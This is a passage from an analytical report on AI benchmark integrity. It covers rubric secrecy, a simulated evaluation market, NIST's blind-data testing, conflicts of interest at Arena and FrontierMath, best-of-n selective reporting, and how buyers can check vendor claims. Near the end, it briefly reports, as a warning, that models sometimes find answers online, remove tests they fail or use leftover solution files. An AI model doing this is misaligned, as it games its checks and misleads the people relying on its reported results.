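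A small example shows how this works. A benchmark scores reports on accuracy and clarity, and a developer spends a share $x$ of its effort on accuracy and the rest on clarity. If accuracy has weight $w$, the score is

$$S=wx+(1-w)(1-x)$$

If the developer knows that $w=0.8$, it does best by putting all its effort into accuracy, which gives 0.8, compared with 0.5 for dividing the effort equally. If the author instead secretly chooses between $w=0.8$ and $w=0.2$ with equal probability, putting everything into accuracy gives either 0.8 or 0.2, while dividing the effort equally gives 0.5 for certain. Both average 0.5, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both skills.

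Hiding the weights gives a developer that doesn't mind risk no reason to change its behavior. A developer even has a reason to take risks if it can enter many versions, because it can build one for accuracy and another for clarity, then publish whichever scores higher. Hidden weights are therefore much less useful on a leaderboard that allows selective reporting. Ederer, Holden and Meyer's result also assumes that the worker knows more than the employer about which tasks it is better at, which is probably true of AI developers.

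The argument also assumes that the extra effort would be gaming. If a developer responds to a published criterion about false prices by making its agent check prices, the public should want the developer to know the criterion. In other models, secrecy can backfire. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) find that a hidden rule can end up less accurate when its author doesn't know what people believe the rule to be. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) find that people who share their results can work out a hidden rule, which leaves others at a disadvantage. Girit and colleagues' agents similarly learned from a hidden rubric's scores what it rewarded.

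These models concern workers, applicants and other people responding to a rule, and none was tested on AI benchmarks. They plausibly support leaving some uncertainty, particularly about individual tasks, but they don't establish how much an author should hide.

### A simulated market

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when benchmarks become private. The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 simulated months, developers decide how to spend their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers, the regulator and funders respond. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in one set of runs, and fixed rules made them in another.

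Each developer's product has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Benchmarks weight these areas differently, and so do customers. For each of 13 benchmarks, the researchers measured

$$g=\text{published score}-\text{satisfaction of the best-matched customers}$$

A positive gap means that customers get less than the benchmark score indicates. In the runs with language models, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

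The gap between public and private scores could widen because the private version of a benchmark rewards a somewhat different mix of skills. Suppose a clinical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning a weight of 0.35, and a product scores 0.50 on knowledge and 0.70 on reasoning. Its overall score is 0.57. If the private version weights the two skills equally, the overall score rises to 0.60, even though the product has not improved.

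When the private tests kept the same weights as the public ones, the gap did not widen consistently on any benchmark. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little came from developers changing what they built. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy discourages gaming. The researchers also chose the size of the difference in weights, which represents several real problems, including memorization and training for the test.

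Dave and colleagues also chose the customers' needs and the starting abilities, and calculated satisfaction from both. The results depend on these assumptions. When the rule-based runs began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened. Measuring satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety reversed the direction for four of the 13 benchmarks. No real customers took part, and Dave and colleagues say that the simulation "predicts no real market".

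Before replacing public tasks with private ones, a benchmark author can have experts compare the skills that the two sets require. Researchers could then test the prediction on a real benchmark by comparing public scores, private scores and users' ratings of the same agents.

### A government test with blind data

In July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) program, which extends the idea behind the face recognition tests to other uses of AI. An organization with unpublished data can submit it along with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so the developers can't train on the data. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

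NIST plans to publish the name of each model, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty, so readers will see much more of the test's design than of its content. A neutral host could be especially useful for organizations that have realistic data but can't release it.

The program is still small. NIST's July road map describes it launching with three tests and results from a single model, and eventually aiming for hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. The first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. None tests agents on open-ended work, and NIST has not yet shown that the arrangement suits a task that needs a harness, a long trial and a rubric. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page also warns against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

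### What to do with the rubric

Publishing a rubric can reveal a test's answers because the criteria often contain them, whereas publishing the scoring method of a multiple-choice test reveals none. A developer who reads the criterion "Warns the client that the recommended supplier is a competitor" learns both how the judge grades the report and what the agent should find. Truong and colleagues don't fully resolve this overlap between content and design. They define the scoring rule as content, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the design that authors should publish.

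A sensible solution is to publish the general standard and keep the specific finding private. For example, the test's author could announce that reports must investigate who owns the recommended suppliers, without revealing which supplier has a troublesome owner. The scoring formula, the essential conditions and the penalties can also be public, since readers can't interpret a score without them. The judge's identity and its error rates against experts can be public too, because readers need them to check for favoritism.

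Publishing even a general standard will change what developers build. Agents may start investigating ownership properly, or they may add a paragraph about ownership to every report because it raises their score. A blind comparison by purchasing managers who don't use the rubric would help show which has happened. If scores rise but the managers like the reports no better, developers have probably learned how to score well with the judge without making the reports more useful.

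Sample tasks let outsiders see how the general standard works in practice. Each sample should come with its full rubric, several attempts of different quality and the judge's verdicts. The author should choose the samples at random from the finished tasks, because hand-picked ones may be unusually free of faults. *LeakScale* (2026) recommends keeping private variants of public tasks, so that authors can measure how much exposure has raised scores.

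Delayed release eventually makes every task public. An author with 120 tasks could publish 30 each year and write 30 new ones. At the 28 hours per prompt that ResearchRubrics required, the replacements would take about 840 hours a year. The author could also publish a digital fingerprint of each private task and rubric before testing, which would let anyone confirm later that nobody had changed them. The main drawback is that a buyer may sign a contract a year before someone discovers that the test was faulty.

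An outside inspector can find such faults sooner. After signing a confidentiality agreement, the inspector can read the private tasks, run the reference solutions and have experts grade a sample of attempts. The benchmark's author should not choose which tasks the inspector sees or be able to block the findings. The inspector can then publish the share of faulty tasks and the judge's error rates without revealing any questions. But if the inspector uses a commercial AI model to look for faults, the private tasks will go to another vendor.

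## Who controls a benchmark and what they gain from it

An outside inspector can confirm that a benchmark's tasks are sound, but the owner has already decided what they cover. Suppose the owner sells an agent that compares prices well but investigates companies badly. The owner could write 20 purchasing tasks about prices and five about who owns the suppliers. The benchmark would then favor the owner's agent even if every task were fair and every score correct.

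### The decisions that give control

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) lists four decisions through which a benchmark's producer shapes how people see AI progress: which abilities to measure, how to weight them, how hard to make the tasks, and when to retire the test. Whoever runs the test also decides which products to test and when, who can see the tasks beforehand, and which results to publish.

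Weights can decide which agent wins a benchmark, just as they can within a rubric. Suppose agent A scores 80% on spreadsheet tasks and 50% on reports, while agent B scores 60% and 65%. A leads by 65% to 62.5% if both kinds of task count equally, but B leads by 63.5% to 59% if reports make up 70% of the total. A benchmark's owner can get the same effect by including more reports, without announcing any weights. Esposito and Zhang suspect that this selection matters more in practice than open changes to the weights.

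Several kinds of organization now make these decisions. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes, has become a company called Arena.

| Organization | Test | What it decides | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | FrontierCode 2.0 | Tasks, criteria and judge | Sells a coding agent |
| Scale AI | SEAL leaderboards | Private tasks and scoring thresholds | Sells training data to AI developers |
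| Arena | Public leaderboard | Which models appear, and how votes become scores | Sells evaluations to developers it ranks |
| Stanford University | HELM | Tasks and metrics | No competing product |
| NIST | AITE program | How to run the tests and what to report | No product to sell |

Arena's growth suggests what this position is worth. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023 and started selling detailed analyses of its users' votes in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualized revenue from this service reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

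AI developers are among the customers of Arena, the company that ranks their models. No evidence has emerged that paying Arena improves a model's rank. Sacra's analyst note *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reasonably argues that Arena has a lot to lose from bias, because its customers are paying for a leaderboard that people trust.

### Choosing the test or the result

Esposito and Zhang say flattering test design is normal in markets where companies control the tests of their own products, but they don't measure how often it happens. A company's benchmark can also favor its rivals. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0. Ownership is a good reason to look closely at what the tasks cover, but it is weak evidence of bias.

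The evidence for selective reporting is better. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that it had customized to appeal to human voters. Arena said at the time that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the version Meta had released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation, which seems fair, although LeCun did not say which results were affected.

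### The best of ten equal agents

A developer can also inflate its score without misreporting any number. Suppose it builds $n$ variants of an agent that are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$. Their measured scores differ only because of independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best variant is

$$E[\text{best}]=\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

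where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. For ten variants, the integral is 1.54. If all ten have a true score of 60% and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer can expect to publish a score of about 63.1%.

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants:

| Variants tested | Expected gain, in standard deviations of noise |
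|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Rerunning one agent and publishing only its best score works the same way. In Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, the best of ten runs typically scored about 1 to 3 points above the average.

If the variants differ in true quality, the one with the highest score also tends to be better than average. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best of ten is expected to score $1.54\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$ above the average. With $\sigma=\tau=2$ points, the expected published lead is 4.4 points, and half of it is real because quality and error have equal variances, as in the earlier example.

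### The dispute over Arena's leaderboard

A public argument in 2025 centered on how much of such a lead is real. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It sampled votes between January and March 2025 and found 27 unpublished variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and none from academic labs. A company could see each variant's score in private and publish only the score it preferred.

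The paper is less clear about how much this raised scores. It gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena correctly replied that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

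Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, and a gap of 17 points or more between identical models would arise by chance about 27% of the time. But a developer could benefit from this noise by entering the same model several times and keeping the highest score. The margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical copies would be expected to score about 17 points above the model's true score. The noise shrinks with more votes, which is why Arena's estimate is lower.

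Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of this gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. Arena considers it good when testing helps developers find their best model. This benefits buyers if voters' preferences match what buyers need and the company releases the version it tested, but neither condition is guaranteed. For example, voters liked Meta's customized version of Llama 4, but Meta released a different version.

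Early testing also gives developers data, because a model's provider can receive the user's prompt each time the model takes part in a vote. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers entered three model variants of their own instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

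To find out whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with and without it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. With 70% Arena data it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the leaderboard itself. The result is still good evidence that training on a test's usual prompts can raise scores on that kind of test far more than it raises general ability. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. Singh and colleagues did not show that any particular company had trained on the data.

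Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. Arena replied that it had run nine pre-release tests for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The paper counts four such tests on the main leaderboard and says they were part of the study. Arena also denied having a secret policy, noting that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, so the earlier rules had evidently not made this clear.

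The researchers asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit the number of private variants, remove models evenly across open and closed licenses, show models to users more fairly, and list every model it removes. Arena's April 2026 rules include a public list of retired models, which meets the last request. The rules now openly allow any provider to test multiple variants. A developer that shows a model on Arena just before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

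Arena also changed how it treats scores from private tests. Under an earlier policy, the company, then called LMArena, specially marked scores if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Now any model tested anonymously before its release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce any gain from lucky earlier votes. If the final score gives equal weight to the old votes and an equal number of new ones, half of that gain remains, and it shrinks further only as more votes come in.

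Arena's rules still don't require developers to publish every score. Arena sends the results of private tests only to the developer, who may withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and the rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants a developer can test. Arena also still shares users' conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. Developers who test early therefore have a documented advantage in access to private scores and data, though its effect on today's rankings is unknown.

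### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and OpenAI paid for. Readers did not know about the payment when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and highlighted a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. According to a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems were not told of OpenAI's involvement, even after the announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization had made mistakes.

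Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and they argue that such deals invalidate the idea of AI evaluation. That conclusion is too strong, because funding and access are documented here but training on the problems is not, and paying experts to write hard tests is useful. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that readers of the o3 announcement could not judge the result properly without knowing who owned the questions.

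The holdout set makes it possible to check whether a model was trained on the other 250 problems, because a model that has memorized their solutions should do worse on the 50 it hasn't seen. However, the check would miss a few memorized answers. If a model truly solves 25% of problems in both groups, the difference between its two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points.

A developer can use a test to guide development without training on it, by running it on each new version of its agent and keeping the changes that raise the score. If the test is good, this also helps buyers because the agent gets better at the work, but if the test is narrow, the developer's choices gradually fit its peculiarities. Rivals without access can't train on the test or use it to guide development, so a private test can be a commercial advantage even if nobody publishes a score on it.

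### Selling both tests and training data

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI trained a small model on rubric criteria, showing that the same expert work can serve as a test and as training material. A company that owns a rubric can therefore grade agents with it, train its own agent on the criteria, or sell similar tasks and criteria to other developers.

The markets for evaluation and training data also overlap. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply developers with human feedback and other expert work for training. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in early 2026, according to The Next Web. A supplier may therefore earn much more from training data than from evaluation, which gives it a reason to design tests that reveal weaknesses its data can fix.

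Those weaknesses may well be real, and a developer can benefit from learning about them and buying training data to fix them. The sale would be harmful if the data closely resembled the supplier's private test, a possibility that Truong and colleagues raised about Scale AI. Outsiders could check whether the supplier's customers do better on its test than on independent tests of the same skill. A gap might still have an innocent explanation, such as customers having bought data for exactly that skill.

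### Why companies may underinvest in valid tests

If reliable tests are so useful, companies might be expected to produce enough of them. Esposito and Zhang use an economic model to explain why they may not. They write an agent's benchmark score as

$$s=q+\xi+\frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is its real quality, $\xi$ is systematic bias (from contamination, for instance), $\varepsilon$ is random error, and $B$ is the benchmark's validity. Higher validity shrinks the random error.

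In the model, a task contributes most to validity when developers have not been able to prepare for it and its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current agents. As agents improve, the easier tasks stop distinguishing between them, and the benchmark's producer has to pay for harder tasks, which fewer experts can write.

The producer bears this cost, but many people share the benefit. Buyers make better decisions, researchers learn which methods work, and regulators get better evidence, usually without paying. If $V(B)$ is the total value of a valid benchmark, $C(I)$ the cost of investing an amount $I$ in it, and the producer earns only a share $\alpha$ of the value, the producer chooses $I$ to maximize

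$$\alpha V(B)-C(I)$$

whereas society would do best by maximizing $V(B)-C(I)$.

Suppose that investing $I$ million dollars in a test creates a total value of $4\sqrt{I}$ million dollars. An extra dollar creates $2/\sqrt{I}$ dollars of value, so society gains from further spending until $I$ reaches 4. If the producer earns half of the value, its return on an extra dollar is only $1/\sqrt{I}$ dollars, so it stops at 1 million dollars when 4 million would have been best for society.

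The logic is sound and applies to many shared goods, but the size of the shortfall depends entirely on $\alpha$, which nobody has measured for benchmarks and which Esposito and Zhang list among the open questions. Arena's revenue suggests that some producers can earn a good deal from evaluation. A benchmark may also attract customers for its owner's other products, such as an agent or training data. But the owner is then rewarded for the attention the test gets, which may have little to do with its validity.

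In a second part of the model, companies can spend money on improving their products or on steering a benchmark towards tasks they are good at. The incentive to steer grows with the reward for a high score and with how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. This prediction follows from assumptions about companies' motives, and Esposito and Zhang don't test it with data on actual benchmarks.

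The wage data come from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation, and cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

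This fits the claim that people who can do such work are scarce. But micro1 sells their services, so it benefits from the belief that their judgement is rare and valuable. The tasks include training work as well as evaluation, and higher pay for hard tasks doesn't show that anyone spends too little on benchmarks.

### The case for a few dominant tests

Concentrated control also has advantages. A shared test lets buyers compare agents from different vendors, which they could not do if each vendor reported results only on its own test. More people look for faults in a shared test, too.

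*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) measures how concentrated influence over benchmarks is, using data on 248 of them. It estimates each benchmark's influence from its citations and its popularity on GitHub, then divides that influence among its authors' institutions. The Gini coefficient was 0.89, where 0 means all institutions have equal influence and 1 means a single institution has all of it. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. Over the same period, AI model development spread to more companies and countries, which makes shared benchmarks more useful.

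The figures are rough because a language model inferred the authors' institutions and the researchers did not merge different names for the same institution. The registry includes only benchmarks with public data and code, so it leaves out private tests such as SEAL. Influence through citations is also different from control over who gets tested and which scores appear. A university group can write a very influential benchmark and have no say in how vendors use it.

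Defenders of the current system can also point out that rivals are free to publish their own tests. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, influence became less concentrated when new benchmarks appeared more often, although a sudden rush made it harder for the field to agree on standards. Stricter penalties for overfitting had little effect. Competition can also improve quality. OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in how its models looked on SWE-Bench Pro, audited the benchmark and found about 30% of the tasks broken.

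Publishing a test is much easier than getting people to use it. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Its failure may have had several causes, but a voting leaderboard needs many users to produce precise scores, and users and developers have good reason to prefer a leaderboard that already has both. A benchmark written by experts needs fewer users but a lot of paid work. ResearchRubrics, for example, took 2,800 hours.

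The benefits of coordination come from many people using the same test, so a company with a stake in the results doesn't need to own it. Competing developers could all report scores on a single test that an independent organization runs.

### Keeping evaluators independent

An evaluator that is a separate company from the developer may still depend on it for access to its models, for income, or for future jobs. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independence. Dave and colleagues describe these conditions as covering access, pay and recusal.

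An evaluator with too little access to a model can't test it properly, and one that fears losing access may soften its findings. Contingent pay, which depends on the result, gives the evaluator a direct reason to report good news. Recusal keeps people with a stake in the outcome, such as shares in the developer, out of the evaluation.

A fixed fee removes the reward for a good score, but the evaluator may still want the developer to hire it again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund instead of paying their own evaluators. Under this proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund, so the fund would also need rules to prevent its contributors from choosing the evaluators together.

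Contracts should protect an evaluator's right to publish. Some database companies have long used license terms, known as DeWitt clauses, that forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Before testing an AI product, an evaluator should check the vendor's current terms for similar restrictions and, if necessary, get written permission to publish unfavorable results. The agreement can let the vendor correct factual errors or remove security details, but not block the report.

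Evaluators can also make selective reporting harder. They can require a developer to name the version that counts before testing starts, or publish the scores of every version tested. If a developer needs private tests during development, evaluators can base the published score only on new trials of the released version. The developer can still choose its best version, but a lucky score in an earlier test doesn't raise the published one.

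Readers also need to know who made the decisions behind a benchmark. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends transparency by default, including enough detail for other evaluators to repeat the work where feasible. Esposito and Zhang would keep current tasks private but disclose who governs a benchmark, how its experts are chosen, and when its tasks are retired. In their model, publishing tasks always lowers validity, because the model includes the risk of contamination but not the chance that outside readers will find faults. For a benchmark with a commercial owner, a useful disclosure would also name its funders, anyone with early access to the tasks, and the customers who buy related training data.

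Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund independent test institutes, much as they fund other scientific measurement. Public money would reduce dependence on vendors, but governments have their own interests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives supporting "confident adoption" of AI as one purpose of better evaluation. A public institute with that goal should also be free to publish results that discourage adoption.

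## How a buyer can check a vendor's benchmark claim

A buyer can check much of a benchmark claim without running the product by asking for the records from a careful test. Suppose the finance director who needs supplier reports reads this in an advertisement: "Our agent scores 65%, five points above its nearest rival." She can't check this claim as written because it doesn't specify which product the vendor tested or which benchmark it used.

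### Turning the advertisement into a checkable statement

She first asks the vendor to fill in the missing parts. These are the answers that an unusually frank (and invented) vendor might give:

| Part of the claim | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.1 on the premium plan, high reasoning effort |
| Benchmark | Version 1.2 of a public test, all 100 office tasks |
| Harness | The vendor's own, with web search |
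| Budget | Up to 60 minutes and $6 per trial |
| Trials | Ten runs with one trial per task; the advertisement gives the best run |
| Grader | An AI judge with the benchmark's rubrics, pass or fail |
| Comparison | The rival's 60% comes from the public leaderboard: one run, 30 minutes, no web search |

The claim now reads: "In the best of ten runs, version 4.1 of the product, on the premium plan, passed 65 of the 100 tasks in version 1.2 of the benchmark, with web search and up to 60 minutes per task. A rival passed 60 in one run, with half the time and no web search." This claim is less impressive, but it is specific enough to test.

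Two official guides can help a buyer decide what else to ask for, although neither is written mainly for buyers. NIST released AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark tests, as a draft in January 2026. It covers agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts is about analyzing and reporting results. It still seems to be a draft, since NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December. A vendor that advertises "compliance with AI 800-2" is therefore referring to voluntary draft advice.

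The other guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026. It doesn't cover agent tests or the interpretation of results, and interpretation is the part a buyer most needs. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members were still discussing the difficulties of evaluating agents when they met in Seoul that month. But the network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and its advice on record-keeping is detailed enough for a buyer to turn into a list of requests for the vendor.

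### Whether the vendor tested the product it sells

The buyer can request the settings file from the test and compare it with the order form. The network advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact state of the test software, and every setting that affects the answers. The serving company matters because the same model can have materially different abilities when different companies run it. One company may accept shorter inputs, for example, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because an agent tested without them may do tasks that the product on sale refuses.

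In the example, the vendor scored 65% with the premium plan but quoted the finance director a price for the standard plan, which uses a smaller model.

A vendor's refusal to share information is stronger evidence of a weak claim when the vendor has few good reasons to refuse. To illustrate with made-up percentages, suppose 2% of vendors with sound evidence and 20% of vendors with weak evidence would refuse to name the tested version. A refusal then multiplies the odds of weak evidence by ten, so a buyer who thought weak evidence was 50% likely should now consider it about 91% likely. Vendors have better reasons to withhold complete trial records, which can contain private tasks or the harness's confidential instructions. If 50% of vendors with sound evidence and 75% of those with weak evidence would withhold these records, a refusal raises the buyer's estimate only from 50% to 60%. Neither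 refusal shows that the score is false, but the buyer should give no credit for that part of the claim until the vendor supplies something else, such as a redacted record or a supervised look at the original.

### Whether the rival had an equal chance

The network distinguishes how agents produce their work from how a judge grades it. Grading should always be the same for every agent. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can hold back another. So a vendor can fairly either give both agents identical conditions or make an equal effort to get the best out of each. The invented vendor did neither, since its own agent had twice as long and could search the web.

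Unequal preparation is harder to see than an unequal time limit. A vendor may spend weeks adjusting its harness to the 100 tasks and then report a score on the same tasks, while the rival runs with its default settings. The network calls failing to separate tuning tasks from scoring tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it recommends setting aside a handful of tasks for exploration, using 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score.

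That advice works poorly for a small benchmark. If the vendor had kept back 25 of the 100 tasks, a score of 65% on them would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The network notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. For an agent benchmark of this size, it is better to tune on the public tasks and take the final score from new ones.

The buyer should ask for the settings the vendor used for the rival's agent and a log of the changes it made to its own agent during testing. If the vendor copied the rival's score from a leaderboard, it may have no settings to give. This weakens the comparison but doesn't suggest that the vendor is hiding something. The rival's license terms may also forbid the vendor from publishing its own test of the rival's agent. An easier alternative is to send the claim to the rival and ask what is wrong with it. The rival also has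 a stake in the answer, but it will probably know if the comparison used an old version of its agent or left out a tool.

### Whether five points is a real lead

For this check, the buyer needs a spreadsheet with the result of every task in every run. In the example, the vendor's agent passed 15 tasks that the rival failed, and the rival passed 10 that the vendor's agent failed. The five-point lead therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the two agents could easily be equally good on tasks like these.

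The spreadsheet also shows that the vendor's ten runs averaged 63%, so two of the five points came from publishing the best run instead of the average. The network recommends labeling each record with the purpose of the run and its relation to other runs, which would make this kind of selection easy to spot. It also considers it good practice to preregister tests, which means writing down and approving the planned tests before getting access to the model. If the vendor had committed in advance to reporting the average, the buyer would have noticed a switch to the best run.

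The same ten runs can also show how consistently the agent passes each task, which the advertisement doesn't mention. In its comments on AI 800-2, Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. Suppose the vendor's agent passed 44 of the 100 tasks in all ten runs. For a finance director who doesn't plan to check every report, 44% is a more useful figure than 65%.

A vendor has little excuse for withholding per-task results on a public benchmark, because the tasks are already public. If the benchmark is private, the vendor can replace task names with numbers, and the buyer can still compare results task by task.

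### Whether known faults affect the score

The benchmark's maintainers are usually the best source for checking a vendor's claim. The buyer can ask them for the list of changes between versions, any audit, and the tasks that users have disputed. She can then ask the vendor for a second score that excludes the disputed tasks.

Suppose the maintainers list 12 disputed tasks out of the 100:

| | Vendor's agent | Rival |
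|---|---|---|
| Disputed tasks passed | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Other tasks passed | 56 of 88 | 56 of 88 |
| Total | 65 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The whole lead comes from tasks that may be faulty. This doesn't prove that the vendor cheated, because some of the disputed tasks may turn out to be sound. But the records of those nine passes are the ones to read first. The network warns that models sometimes find answers online, remove tests that they fail, or discover solution files left in the test environment. The vendor's agent could have found answers online because it had web search, which the rival didn't have.

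A buyer should not assume that an unaudited benchmark has few faults. Audits found many in SWE-Bench Pro, which developers had been using for months. The vendor chose to advertise its result, though it isn't to blame if nobody has audited a benchmark that someone else made.

### Who ran the test and who paid

The buyer should request a signed statement of who wrote the tasks, who paid for the test, who ran it, and who saw the tasks beforehand. If the vendor calls the test independent, she should also request the evaluator's full report instead of the vendor's summary, and ask whether the vendor could have stopped its publication.

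The invented vendor ran the test itself, which is normal. A vendor's own test with complete records can be better evidence than an outside certificate without records. The judge needs more attention, and if it comes from the same model family as the vendor's agent, the buyer should ask how often it agreed with human experts on each agent's work.

A vendor's published score can also influence outside evaluators. The network sensibly advises them to compare early results with the developer's figures, because a large gap may mean that the model is running badly. But an evaluator who looks for errors only when the score is lower than the vendor's will tend to get a final score close to the vendor's. A good report describes what the evaluator changed after the comparison and how much each change moved the score.

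A vendor that calls its test independent but won't name the tester should get no credit for independence. The lack of a government test, however, means little, because NIST's program for testing models on unpublished data is voluntary and accepts only a limited number of outside models in its first phase, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

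### Whether the benchmark resembles the buyer's work

The finance director needs the score for each type of task and several sample tasks with their rubrics. Suppose 15 of the 100 tasks involve purchasing and the agent passed seven of those. Its 47% score on purchasing tasks is more relevant to her than its overall score, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 25 percentage points.

A buyer can also list the last 20 jobs she would have given to the agent and look for a similar task in the benchmark for each one. If she finds a match for only six, the score has little to do with most of her work. A similar task should match the job in subject, files, languages, length and the chance to ask questions. A vendor may have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but it can still describe them in enough detail for this comparison.

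A test can mislead buyers even when experts have labeled the correct answers. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of five AI tools at a US hospital that were tested against expert labels. None of them performed as well as their measured accuracy had led people to expect.

Hardy, Reuel and their team interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked on products, eight did research and three worked on policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but those in product and policy rarely thought a score was enough for an important decision. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One software developer said they had "never seen someone launch or not launch" a product because of a benchmark. An engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful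 for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. They predate the wide use of agents, and most of the participants built or studied AI rather than bought it. The researchers also found them partly through personal contacts and social media. The habit of using scores to eliminate products still makes sense, though, if the benchmark tests something the job requires.

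According to the study, benchmarks began as a way to choose between computers, and public buyers in particular had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly. AI evaluation may be taking on a similar role. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

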